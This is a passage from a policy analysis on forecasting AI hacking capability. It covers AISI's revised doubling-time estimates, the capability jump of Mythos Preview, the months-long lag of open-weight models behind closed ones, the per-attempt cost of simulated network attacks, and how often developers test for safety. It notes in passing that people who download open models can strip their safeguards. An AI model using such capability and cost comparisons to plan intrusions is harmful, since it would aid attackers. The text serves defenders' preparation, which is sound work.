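Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that AGI forecasting as a whole has too few forecasts with known outcomes to tell which methods are well calibrated. Most of the evidence on hacking forecasts comes from one benchmark in one unusually fast year.

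### Wrong rates and missed jumps

A forecast can be too low because progress was faster than assumed all along or because one model jumped ahead of the trend. AISI's estimates have had both kinds of error. Between November 2025 and February 2026, it cut its estimated doubling time from eight months to 4.7 months, and the models released that spring then exceeded both trends. AISI describes its curve as "not a future prediction", and anyone who had used it as one would have underestimated progress both times.

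By a rough calculation, the February revision made up only a small part of the November rate's shortfall. If Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was eight hours, the leading horizon had grown by 4.9 doublings in the 6.3 months since Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose horizon was 16 minutes. At the November rate, it would have grown by 0.8 doublings, which is 4.1 too few. At the February rate, it would have grown by 1.3, which removes about 13% of that shortfall. If Mythos Preview's horizon was three hours, the revision removes about 20%. The rest was either a jump or a further acceleration that had not yet appeared in the data.

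Over longer periods, the rate matters more. A forecast that assumes a doubling time of eight months when the true figure is 4.7 falls behind by about 0.09 doublings a month. The gap is barely noticeable after one quarter but exceeds a full doubling after a year. After about 17 months, the forecast is as far off as if it had missed a one-off jump of seven months (about 1.5 doublings).

Refitting the trend every few months limits the error from a wrong rate but doesn't predict the next jump. To allow for one, a forecaster needs wider intervals. Refitting can make forecasts worse if the forecaster treats a jump as the new normal rate of progress. This happened on a small scale in the AI Digest survey that included the Cybench question. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score on the mathematics test FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%. Before the announcement,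 the median forecast for the end of 2025 was around 30% below the eventual result. Afterwards, it was around 10% too high.

The survey's Cybench question asked only for the score at the end of the year, so the answers can't separate the two kinds of error. A score that rises from 35% to 82% in even monthly steps ends in the same place as one that rises all at once. Quarterly forecasts would have taken respondents little extra time and shown whether a steady rise or a sudden jump had surprised them.

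### How large a jump matters

The time comparable open-weight models take to appear is a practical yardstick, because people who download them can remove their safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best open models trailed the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

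The July range comes from two kinds of test. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few networks to test on. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, gives a similar lag of 5.7 months for an earlier model, GLM-5.

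Mythos Preview's seven-month lead was therefore at least as long as open models' usual lag behind closed ones. The effect on defenders depends on whether open models can copy a jump. On the old trend, closed models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in November 2026, and open models between March and June 2027. If open developers match the jump with their usual delay, they will reach that level between August and November 2026, and defenders will have seven months less to prepare. If open models stay on their old trend, they will still reach it in 2027, and the jump will only lengthen the lag. AISI cautions that its July figures don't predict which of these will happen.

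Cost can fall further when open models catch up. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open. DeepSeek's model was less capable on the networks, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

A lead of about a month would probably change few decisions, since leading models have been arriving a little over two months apart. A four-month lead equals the shortest lag AISI measured, so it is a reasonable minimum for a forecast meant to help defenders. It is also far more likely than a ten-year discontinuity. In the earlier calculation, the chance of at least one four-month surprise in a year was 34% with small shocks and 67% with large ones.

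For AI developers, the interval between safety tests matters more. Suppose a company tests its models every two months and wants its safeguards ready before a model reaches a dangerous level. On top of the time the safeguards take to build, it has to act two months before the trend reaches that level if progress is steady, and nine months before to be ready for a seven-month jump as well. With yearly tests, the nine months become 19. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments would be too slow if AI advances quickly, and that monitoring should look for discontinuities as well as extend trends. The gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview suggests that testing only finished releases may also be too infrequent.
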